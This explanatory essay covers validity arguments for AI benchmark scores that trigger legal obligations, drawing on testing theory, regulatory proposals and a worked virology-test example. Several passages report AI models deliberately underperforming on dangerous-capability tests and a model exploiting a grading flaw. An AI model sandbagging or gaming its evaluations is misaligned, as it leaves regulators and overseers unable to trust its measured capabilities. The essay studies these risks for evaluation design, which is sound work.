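# Requiring validity arguments for AI scores that trigger obligations

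## What a validity argument is

A validity argument sets out the reasons and evidence for interpreting a test score in a stated way and acting on it. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea from the 1950s onward, mostly for exams and personality tests, and researchers have recently applied it to tests of AI models. It matters most when a score has consequences. A cutoff can keep a student out of a course or a doctor out of a profession, and it can now place legal duties on the company behind an AI model.

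The European Union's AI Act works partly in this way. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" is classed as having systemic risk, and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are among the tools for deciding whether a model has such capabilities. The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not set a benchmark score that triggers these duties, but suppose a regulator did. It picks 40 hacking exercises, in each of which the model must break into a small simulated network and retrieve a hidden file, and sets the threshold at 70 percent. A new model solves 31 of the 40, or 77.5 percent, so its developer must take on the new duties.

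Those 31 exercises justify the duties only if four things are true, none of which follows from the number itself. The grader must have counted correctly. The model must do about as well on other exercises of the same sort. Success on exercises must correlate with success against real networks, which have staff watching them. And the duties must be a sensible response to a model with that much skill.

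In testing terms, 31 out of 40 is the *score*. The *construct* is the ability the exercises should measure, here something like skill at breaking into computer networks, which nobody can observe directly. The 70 percent line is the *threshold*, and the duties that begin there are the *obligation*. A score that can start or lift an obligation is a *triggering score*. A developer whose model solves only 12 exercises will want to conclude that the model lacks the skill and that the duties do not apply. This conclusion is a *rule-out claim*, and it needs as much defense as the claim that a high-scoring model has the skill.

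### From constructs to arguments

Before the 1950s, testers mostly validated a test by correlating its scores with an outcome they already trusted, called a criterion. For example, an employer who has applicants manipulate blocks only wants to know whether the scores predict good work. Anxiety and intelligence are harder to validate tests for because neither has a single trusted outcome. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed such cases in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates in people and assumes to show up in their test performance.

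Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims only that the scores predict sweating, that correlation is enough evidence. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more, because the scores might instead reflect something else, such as academic ambition. The scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety and counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the laws linking a construct to other constructs and to observable facts its nomological network, and they held that the construct gets its meaning from this network.

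As with anxiety, the evidence for an AI model's hacking skill has to be indirect, because nobody will deliberately let a model attack hospitals and banks to find out what its score on a hacking exercise should have been.

Two of Cronbach and Meehl's conclusions have aged well. The first is that validation applies to the inferences drawn from a test: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same exercises might support the inference that one model is better than another and fail to support the inference that either is dangerous. The second is that the burden of proof falls on the test. Until the evidence is in, a user may treat scores as suggestions to check by other means, but is not justified in basing final decisions on them. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted test publishers to state the proposed interpretation, how well they think the evidence supports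 it, and what reasoning led them there, and to make the evidence public so that other scientists could attack it. That list covers most of what developers would have to provide under a validity requirement for AI scores.

*Validity* (Messick, 1987), a book-length essay that became the standard chapter on the subject in 1989, brought action into the definition of validity, which Messick describes as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. He crossed two functions of testing (interpretation and use) with two grounds for justifying a test (evidence and consequences) and insisted that the resulting facets belong to a single kind of validity. This matters for scores that trigger obligations because a set of exercises could measure hacking skill very well and still be a poor basis for an obligation, for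 example if the obligation does nothing about hacking.

Critics complained that this definition was too broad to be practical. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, a research report that he reworked into a better-known article in 1992, Kane (1990) attributed the problem to a lack of guidance. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American professions' joint rulebook, more evidence was better than less and quality counted, but testers got little help in choosing which evidence to collect. Without that help, a tester with a limited budget will collect whatever is easiest, which Kane compared to a pilot making excellent time after losing his radio and compass.

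His remedy was to write out the reasoning from score to decision first, and then focus on its most doubtful assumptions. He called this chain of reasoning the interpretive argument and, in his later work, the *interpretation/use argument*. The validity argument is strictly the evaluation of that chain, although people often use the name for the whole document. Shepard (2016) thinks this answers the complaint about practicality because it directs attention to the claims that most need investigating, including those about consequences. That seems right about priorities, but the work still takes considerable effort.

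Kane illustrated the method with a college placement test, which resembles an AI threshold. The college gives new students an algebra test. Those at or above a cutoff take calculus, and those below it take a remedial algebra course. Three of the assumptions behind this policy are easy to see: calculus requires algebra, the test measures the relevant algebra reliably and without systematic error, and the cutoff separates students who know enough algebra from those who do not. Kane also identified assumptions that usually go unstated: the remedial course teaches the missing algebra, students who pass the test would not gain much from the remedial course, and a two-course system is better than redesigning calculus so that everyone can keep up.

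The same reasoning applies to AI. A rule that obliges a developer to tighten security when a model scores above 70 percent is justified only if tighter security reduces the danger that the score indicates, models scoring below 70 percent need it much less, and the rule works better than requiring the same security of everyone. A developer can document the test itself impeccably without addressing any of these conditions.

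### The parts of an argument and the links in the chain

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described everyday reasoning in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), and his description fits each step of such a chain. An argument starts from *data*, such as the fact that the model solved 31 of 40 exercises, and ends in a *claim*, such as that the model can break into the network of an ordinary company. A *warrant* is the general rule that justifies the step from data to claim, such as "models that solve most of these exercises can usually break into ordinary company networks." *Backing* is the support for that rule, for instance a study in which earlier models' exercise scores tracked their success on a realistic replica of a company's systems. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the rule fails, for instance that the solutions were in the training data or that the exercises lack the defenders that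 real networks have.

Ordinary score reports include the data and the claim but not the warrant. Kane observed that testers leave most of the interpretive argument implicit when they report results, and often even while they develop the test. He also thought the argument's faults were more likely to be doubtful assumptions than bad logic, since errors of logic are easier to spot and fix.

Kane's chain, in the form now common, has four links.

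| Link | The step it makes | The hacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From what the model did to a score | The grader marks an exercise as solved only when the model really retrieved the hidden file. |
| Generalization | From this score to the score on similar tasks | A model that solved 31 of these 40 exercises would solve about the same share of a fresh set. |
| Extrapolation | From performance on the test to performance on the real task | A model that does well on the exercises would also do well against a working company's network. |
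| Decision | From a conclusion about the model to an action | A model that can break into company networks should have the stricter security duties. |

Burstein and LaFlair (2024) explain in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* why the scoring link matters to the whole argument. If an automated grader is biased or does not capture performance on the construct, good evidence for the other links cannot make up for it. They describe an experiment in which researchers at the Educational Testing Service invited people to trick its essay-scoring software. Irrelevant features, such as length achieved by repetition, affected the scores. The invented test would have the same fault if an AI model found a flaw in the grading script and collected points without breaking into anything.

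Statistics helps most with generalization. If the 40 exercises are a random sample from a large pool and the results are independent, a success rate of 31 in 40 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 88 percent, which includes the threshold of 70 percent. The score therefore does not settle whether the model is above or below the threshold across the whole pool, let alone on real networks. A test author who wants the score to settle this needs more exercises or a different threshold.

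More data of the same kind will not help with extrapolation. Testing on ten thousand simulated networks without defenders would narrow the interval almost to nothing, but the regulator would learn no more about networks with defenders. Extrapolation is probably the weakest step in the argument for AI thresholds, because staging the real task is often unethical or illegal.

The number of links is a matter of convenience. According to Burstein and LaFlair, Carol Chapelle and colleagues used six for the Test of English as a Foreign Language, adding one at the start (the tasks require the same abilities as the target setting), one in the middle (the construct explains the performance) and one at the end (the scores are meaningful to their users and have good effects on teaching).

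### The four steps applied to machine learning

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophy-of-science paper that a journal accepted in August 2026, adapt this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. They put the core of it in one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

*M(F)* is the measurement of a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of additional assumptions, and *I* is the inference that someone wants to draw. The measurement and assumptions together imply the inference, but the measurement alone usually does not. So if *A* fails, *I* is unsupported but may still be true. For example, a regulator who rejects a developer's argument for a low hacking score has not learned that the model is dangerous, so a rule has to specify what happens after the rejection.

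Their procedure, which they take from educational measurement, has four steps:

1. Define the intended inference, including the construct and how far the inference should reach.
2. Specify the validity conditions under which each part of the inference would hold.
3. Collect evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, and run through the steps again.

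The first two steps produce Kane's interpretation/use argument, and the last two produce his validity argument. Constraining the claim separates the exercise from advocacy, because a tester who follows the procedure honestly will often end up with a narrower claim than the one he started with.

That happened in Freiesleben and Zezulka's case study of ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, and computer vision researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka break that inference into three parts. The first, generalization, extends the result to other data like ImageNet. The other two come from splitting Kane's extrapolation into a step to other benchmarks and a step to the task of image classification itself, which they call conceptualization.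 When a team led by Benjamin Recht rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Other studies found the same pattern on other sets of images. About a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label, so it isn't always clear what counts as an error. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will err elsewhere.

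This is reassuring for researchers who want to track progress, but it is a problem for anyone setting a threshold, which needs an absolute level. If a fresh set of hacking exercises lowered the invented model's score by 11 percentage points, from 77.5 to 66.5 percent, the model would no longer have its duties, even though it would still outscore every model it outscored before. Image classifiers are not language models, and the drop may be smaller or larger for other tests. But relying on rankings, which preserved the ImageNet inference, is of little use to a regulator whose rule is based on a specific score.

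Their other case study, from sociology, bears on rule-out claims. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how American teenagers were doing at 15, from survey data on their families since birth. All did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. They do not conclude that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because the data had limits that could also explain the results. It covered only 4,242 families but recorded 12,942 features, and later interviews turned up influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong social network outside the immediate family. Similarly, a developer can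 treat a low hacking score as evidence of inability only after ruling out weak prompting, missing tools and too little time as explanations. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for the effort to rule these out by bringing out the model's full capability.

Kane gives three conditions for the decision rule itself. It should reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, be fair across subgroups, and not have bad effects on the wider system compared with alternative rules. In AI, the third condition needs the most scrutiny, because developers who run their own tests have a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score would bring them burdensome obligations.

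### The objection that validity belongs to the test

Not everyone accepts that validity is about arguments. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. On this view, validity is a fact about the test. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand, and it did so before anyone had a good explanation of why. Judgments about a test's consequences and use may be important, but they are separate from its validity.

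The objection is strong where documents carry legal weight. A persuasive validity argument can be wrong, and a reviewer who judges it by its prose may approve a test that measures nothing. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the two accounts are complementary, because Borsboom's concerns what validity is and Kane's concerns how anyone could know that an inference is sound. A regulator can address only Kane's question, because the only way to tell whether a test is valid is to reason from evidence.

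The reply works, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The author of a validity argument should state the remaining part as an assumption, that more hacking skill causes higher scores on these exercises and little else does. This assumption can be tested. If a model's score jumps after it is exposed to the solutions but its performance on new exercises doesn't, something other than skill raised the score.

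A test can be valid in Borsboom's sense without establishing what decision should follow from its scores. Even a perfect thermometer does not determine the temperature at which a school should close. Kane made the same point about scores in general in 2013. He argued that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it, and that the interpretation may still be valid if the use is rejected. A score that triggers an obligation therefore needs support for both its interpretation and its use.

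### Safety cases

Validity arguments are easy to confuse with safety cases, which some AI developers also write. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and other hazardous systems, with uneven results. A validity argument also includes claims, evidence and a search for whatever might defeat them, but the tester who writes it is defending one interpretation and one use of a score, not the safety of a system.

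Suppose the developer of the model that solved only 12 of the 40 exercises wants to release it. The safety case for the release might rest on that low score, on software that monitors users for criminal requests, and on the developer's ability to shut down accounts quickly. A validity argument would cover only whether 12 out of 40 shows that the model lacks the skill. That argument could be sound and the safety case could still fail because the monitoring does not work. The safety case could also hold despite a bad validity argument, if the monitoring and the shutdowns are enough. Unlike a safety case, a validity argument can also succeed by showing that a model that scored 31 out of 40 is as capable as the score suggests and that its developer should take on the duties.

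## The proposals to require such arguments for AI evaluations

Developers of AI benchmarks can already publish a validity argument with a benchmark, and about half publish something of the kind. The best count is in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The study started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search for language model benchmarks cut these to 2,189. A small language model screened out the irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers read the rest and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

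Of these 445 papers, 53.4 percent gave some evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors say it measures, counting even those that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Most papers (78.2 percent) defined the ability being measured, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 16 percent estimated the uncertainty in their scores or ran a statistical test, so most readers could not tell whether a score of 77.5 percent really differs from a threshold of 70.

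These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which would include many developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety tests seem no better, though. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes a 2026 review that found a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then the model's responses into a number, with little guidance for people deciding on deployment about what the number implies.

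Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that ends by asking authors to explain each choice they made in going from the definition of an ability to claims about it. Authors should say why they skipped any item, but there is no penalty for ignoring the checklist. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) give a reason to doubt that voluntary advice will be enough. They observe that growing awareness of benchmarks' flaws does not seem to have made benchmarks less important, and conclude that the authority of benchmarks cannot rest on measurement quality alone.

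### Justify the assumptions or stop

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes the strictest rule. Developers would publish a list of the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, leaving out anything that might alert attackers to a new threat. Third-party experts would review the justifications. If the list were missing or the experts found it inadequate, the developer would have to stop development and some deployments.

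Their main concern is the rule-out claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For an existing model, they think this claim rests on three assumptions:

1. *Comprehensive threat modeling.* Evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. *Proxy task validity.* A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task.
3. *Adequate capability elicitation.* Evaluators have brought out the model's full capability.

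The second assumption is demanding because a low score rules out the danger only if success on the test is *necessary* for success at the real task. For a high score to establish the danger, success on the test must be *sufficient*. In the invented test of 40 hacking exercises, a model that solves only 12 might still get into a company's network by writing convincing emails to the staff. The score would be accurate, and it might even track technical skill well, but it would not rule out a break-in.

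Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the concern is people misusing a model. Evaluators would need to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They would also need an advantage over the public, such as access to a version of the model that has no safety training and that they can train further, while ordinary users get only monitored access. When the concern is a model acting on its own, the first assumption is much harder to justify, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the other two. The model might find routes to harm that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

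A developer might want that too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. The models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless tests, so an outsider who saw only the scores would have had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

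Developers also try to forecast whether their *next* model will be dangerous, because some models may be unsafe even to create. They look for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts:

1. Evaluators have considered all the threats relevant to the next models. Developers cannot justify this now for misuse, and it is not feasible for models acting on their own.
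2. The test tasks measure the precursor capabilities well. This has the same difficulties as proxy task validity for existing models.
3. The precursors are necessary for the dangerous capabilities. Nobody can rigorously justify this at present.
4. Evaluators have fully elicited the precursors. This has the same difficulties as elicitation for existing models.
5. Enough additional training compute separates the precursors from the dangerous capabilities for tests to catch the precursors in time. Nobody can robustly justify this either.
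6. Evaluators track everything that raises capability, including data and algorithms as well as compute. This may be feasible if developers have to report honestly.
7. The forecasts are accurate. Evaluators have no track record yet, and may not get many generations of models in which to build one.

The fifth assumption depends on how often developers test. Suppose a developer tests after every doubling of training compute, and the dangerous skill appears at 1.5 times the compute at which its precursor appears. Both could emerge between two tests, in which case the precursor would give no warning.

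Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions behind evaluations of high-risk systems to hold with very high probability, and they believe that several cannot be justified today. Applied now, their rule would probably stop the development of high-risk models. That is the right result for someone who thinks these models could cause a catastrophe, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants evaluations to separate the dangerous models from the others, since every developer of a high-risk model would fail. A regulator could avoid the halt by adopting only the paper's milder principle that evaluations with unjustified assumptions are still worth running, but nobody should use them to argue that a model is safe.

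### State the claim before deployment

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, proposes a less demanding requirement. Before an AI system is used in a critical area such as healthcare, its developer would have to state which capability claims the evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them. The brief does not specify a reviewer or a penalty, so a regulator would have to decide on both.

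Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that someone might base on a high score, each broader than the one before:

- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialized scientific fields.
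- The model has general reasoning abilities that go beyond current human specialization.

They ask whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the intended construct, generalizes to other settings, and has acceptable consequences when people act on its results. By their own grading, which they admit is subjective, GPQA mostly supports the narrowest claim. The claim about scientific fields in general would need questions from areas such as medicine and engineering, and some that are not multiple choice. The claim about general reasoning is largely unsupported and would need evidence such as a correlation with scores on real graduate exams and good performance on reasoning outside science.

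*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind the brief, gives the general principle that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it is from what the test measured. It also allows for narrowing a claim that is too broad, which gives a reviewer an option besides accepting or rejecting the argument.

The GPQA example is about companies that claim too much, but a threshold that triggers obligations can give them a reason to claim too little. A developer advertising a model would like to say that a high GPQA score shows graduate-level reasoning. If the same score brought expensive duties, the developer would prefer to say that it shows only skill at multiple-choice questions. Letting developers choose the claim therefore works poorly when a score triggers obligations. The regulator should fix the claim in advance, and the developer should have to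 say whether the evidence supports it.

### Set standards for the tests

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, want the EU to set standards for evaluations of general-purpose AI. They propose four requirements:

| Requirement | What it means | An example of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true in the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. | Evidence that the test questions were not in the training data |
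| External validity | The result says something about the model's behavior outside the test. | Help from domain experts in designing the tasks, and strong elicitation |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results. | Secure release of the evaluation's code and data |
| Portability | Other institutions can run the test on their own equipment. | Software that works with any model |

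Meta's safety tests of its Llama 3 model illustrate a failure of external validity. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for people removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply with some further training. According to Paskov and colleagues, the result is therefore a weak guide to the model's real-world risks.

A taskforce of vetted independent researchers would write and update the standards, approve outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of evaluations. Developers would supply documentation and access to their models. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office could respond to an evaluation's results by requesting more information, demanding safety measures, taking a model off the market or, in extreme cases, imposing fines. They do not say what should happen when the evaluation itself falls short of the standards.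 The EU's later Code of Practice contains its own validity duties. Lighter alternatives include standards for what developers report.

Good standards would make a validity argument easier to write and check, but they would not replace it. Reproducibility and portability let an outsider confirm a score, but they don't show what the score means. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while systematically failing to measure part of the construct. Paskov and colleagues themselves worry that standards could create a false sense of security and deter new evaluators by adding procedures. Eriksson and colleagues come closer to a validity requirement by calling for a standard method of judging which benchmarks regulators can trust, rather than for standard benchmarks.

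### The proposals of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a proposal written specifically for scores that trigger a developer's obligations. The closest is the "Validity Case" of Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which concerns AI systems that judge people. An institution that wants to rely on such a system would answer seven questions:

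1. What claim will support the decision?
2. Do the observations support the meaning given to them?
3. What could undermine the inference?
4. Why does the evidence apply here?
5. What reliance is justified?
6. Who must answer a challenge?
7. When must reliance change?

The company providing the system would supply evidence about what the system can do, the institution using it would justify the local use, and a designated assessor would check both. Mukundan and colleagues want this assessor to be independent when the consequences are severe, people contest the assumptions, or the institution's incentives threaten a credible review. All of these conditions could easily hold for a dangerous-capability test.

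They also specify what happens after the review. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient, the institution must get more evidence, narrow the use or postpone it. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend reliance on the system and reconsider past decisions.

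Their worked example is an employer who automatically rejects applicants if a model predicts they will leave within a year, and whose managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The model predicts well for people the employer hired in the past. An assessor would still strike out the claim about diligence, since people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers. The employer would also need evidence about applicants in general before it could reject anyone automatically, because it doesn't know how long the people it turned down would have stayed.

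Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds a check that any reviewer of a chain of inferences could use. Reynolds points out that well-supported links may still fail to form a chain:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here *Warr* means that an inference has enough support for its declared use. Even when there is good evidence for each of the inferences *C₁* and *C₂*, there may not be good evidence for making one after the other.

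Reynolds uses an invented legal example to show that two sound studies may not establish that a tool's reviewed work is reliable. In one study, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In the other, lawyers catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by a research tool. Suppose the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20 percent of requests. Neither study tested for this, and a missing case leaves no false citation for the lawyers to catch, so a fifth of the memos would be defective.

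To find such gaps, Reynolds would have the evaluator record five things at each end of every link: the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A mismatch between the end of one link and the start of the next shows that the argument needs more evidence there. Even if all five match, an average can hide a problem. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of errors on average may catch far fewer of the errors that the highest-scoring systems make. Such averages are risky for thresholds, which are supposed to pick out the highest-scoring systems.

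Reynolds classifies each link as supported, defeated or unresolved, but a regulator would still need a rule for the unresolved ones. It would also need a rule for capabilities that have no test, since a developer cannot write a validity argument without a score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

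### What happens when the argument fails

A *default rule* determines what happens to an obligation when the validity argument is missing or inadequate. The regulator could order a halt, treat the threshold as reached, or disregard the score.

Suppose the developer of the model that solved 12 of the 40 hacking exercises claims that the security duties do not apply. The reviewers reject its validity argument because the developer gave the model no hacking tools and only ten minutes per exercise. Nobody knows whether the model has the skill. The table shows what each rule would mean for this developer, and for one whose model solved 31 exercises but whose validity argument also failed. It assumes that the law imposes the duties only when a model's skill has been demonstrated.

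| Default rule | 12 of 40, argument rejected | 31 of 40, argument rejected | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Work stops until the argument passes. | Work stops until the argument passes. | The developer must show that the test is sound, whatever the score. |
| Treat the threshold as reached | The duties apply. | The duties apply. | The developer must show that the model lacks the skill. |
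| Disregard the score | No duties apply without other evidence. | No duties apply without other evidence. | The regulator must show that the model has the skill. |

A halt favors people who would suffer if the model were dangerous, developers who can afford large evaluation teams, and competitors in countries without the rule. It heavily burdens a developer whose argument is faulty, even if the model is harmless or the developer would gladly accept the duties.

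Treating the threshold as reached also protects the public, but it lets developers skip the argument and accept the duties if they think the duties are less burdensome. The argument then works as an application for an exemption, and the developers with the most reason to apply are those who can show that their models are weak. This advantage disappears if crossing the threshold means a ban, because a developer without an argument would then have to stop.

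Disregarding the score favors developers, especially those with dangerous models. The developer whose model solved 31 exercises would escape the duties if reviewers rejected the argument, so it would have a strong incentive to write a bad argument. If the law instead imposes the duties on every model until someone shows that it lacks the skill, disregarding a low score leaves the duties in place, just as treating the threshold as reached would.

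A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the skill, *L* the expected harm if a skilled model has no extra security, *r* the share of that harm that the duties prevent, *c* the cost of the duties and *h* the cost of a halt. If a halt prevents all the harm, the expected costs are:

$$\text{disregard: } pL \qquad \text{reached: } c + p(1-r)L \qquad \text{halt: } h$$

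Suppose the duties cost €20 million and prevent 90 percent of the harm, and a halt costs €200 million. If the harm would be €1 billion, imposing the duties is better than disregarding the score once *p* exceeds about 2.2 percent, and a halt is never better than the duties. If the harm would be €100 billion, a halt becomes the best option once *p* exceeds 1.8 percent. These numbers are invented, and a halt prevents less harm if a competitor builds the same model anyway. Still, judging by this example, much of the disagreement between Barnett and Thiergart and more moderate reformers seems to be about the size of the possible harm and how much of it safeguards would prevent, rather than about validity.

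The regulator will not know *p* either, since the rejected argument was supposed to help estimate it. When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under each of them. Better protection against theft of the model might be worth its cost whether or not the model can hack, in which case the regulator can require it without settling that question. A ban on release would be much harder to justify this way.

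Mukundan and colleagues also insist that uncertainty must not count as proof of a bad personal attribute, which seems to favor disregarding the score. The principle is persuasive for job applicants, who would otherwise have to disprove claims about their own character. It is less persuasive for an AI developer, who controls the model and can usually run a better test. Treating the threshold as reached also denies the developer an exemption that the evidence doesn't support, without requiring anyone to declare the model dangerous.

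When a low score lacks a sound validity argument, treating the threshold as reached seems the best default, as long as the duties are affordable and prevent most of the harm. A high score needs a different rule because the developer may benefit if the argument fails. The regulator or an independent evaluator should defend the test before anyone uses it, and a developer who disputes a high score should have to show what went wrong.

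## A worked argument: from a biology test score to a safeguard decision

Suppose an AI developer has promised stronger biological safeguards for any model that answers at least 60 of 100 practical virology questions correctly. The safeguards are filters for dangerous requests, identity checks on some users and better protection against theft of the model. A new model answers 57 questions correctly, and the developer wants to release it without the extra safeguards. Written out along Kane's chain, its argument makes four claims:

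1. *Scoring.* The answer key is right, and the model really gave 57 correct answers.
2. *Generalization.* The model would also score below 60 percent on other questions of the same kind.
3. *Extrapolation.* A model that scores below 60 percent would not much improve a novice's chances of doing dangerous laboratory work.
4. *Decision.* A model that helps novices so little does not need the stronger safeguards.

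The developer and its numbers are invented, but the test has a real counterpart. Researchers have also tried to measure how much AI models help novices in a laboratory.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 with SecureBio, a nonprofit. Its questions ask the test taker to work out why an experiment has gone wrong or what to do next. According to the research organization Epoch AI, many questions include images, and many rely on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up in the lab rather than from books. The questions are also meant to be impossible to find online.

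Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading virologists, each taking part of the 322-question test, averaged 22 percent. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialties. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent, and such results had influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. The invented model's 57 percent would therefore be an ordinary score for a leading model at that time.

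The question format affects what these percentages mean. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions with 4 to 10 statements each, where the test taker must pick all the true ones. A random guess on a four-statement question is right about one time in 16, so luck explains little of a high score. But the format also hides partial knowledge. A model that judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would score 59 percent on questions with five statements and only 35 percent on questions with ten. A developer could therefore lower an unchanged model's score below the threshold by adding statements to the questions.

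A rule also has to specify the version of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model Beam, reports that the full test has 279 questions. The developer left out the 172 that need images and used the other 107, on which experts averaged 21.1 percent. It warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the complete test and describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A developer making a rule-out claim would need to explain why the missing image questions don't matter, since a novice in a laboratory can easily photograph a dish of cells and upload the picture.

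Elicitation also matters. Zhang and colleagues used zero-shot prompting, in which the models saw the question without worked examples. That may be enough to show that a model is strong, but a developer whose model scored 57 percent that way should also report its results with better prompts, search tools and several attempts, because a determined user would try all of these.

### What 57 out of 100 can rule out

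Statisticians understand well how to use a model's score on some questions to estimate its expected score on similar ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the questions are independent of the model (so the developer did not train on them), they are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them.

Start with the number of questions. The developer claims that the model's true success rate is below 60 percent, so it needs an upper bound, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the score. For 57 percent on 100 questions, the usual one-sided 95 percent bound is:

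$$0.57 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{100}} \approx 0.65$$

The true rate could plausibly be 65 percent, so the score does not rule out 60. To bring the bound down to 60 percent with the same score, the developer would need this many questions:

$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.57 \times 0.43}{(0.60 - 0.57)^2} \approx 737$$

Even using all 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test would leave the bound at 61.5 percent. Even 737 questions would often be too few, because a model whose true rate is exactly 57 percent will score above 57 percent about half the time and then fail to clear the bar. For an 80 percent chance of success, the developer should plan on about 1,700 questions. With only 100 questions, the model would have to score 51 percent or lower to clear the bar.

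Reynolds shows how to turn such bounds into a rule that the parties agree on before the test. In his example, a hypothetical law firm will accept an AI research tool if fewer than 3 percent of its memos still have a serious defect after a lawyer reviews them. With one defect in 200 memos, the upper bound is 2.35 percent, so the claim is supported. With two, the upper bound is 3.11 percent, so the claim is unresolved. With 18, even the lower bound exceeds 3 percent, so the claim is defeated. Whatever the bounds are, the claim is also defeated if the lawyer's review misses a single citation that doesn't lead to a source. By its bounds, the virology developer's claim is also unresolved, since the lower bound for its model is about 49 percent and the upper bound is about 65 percent.

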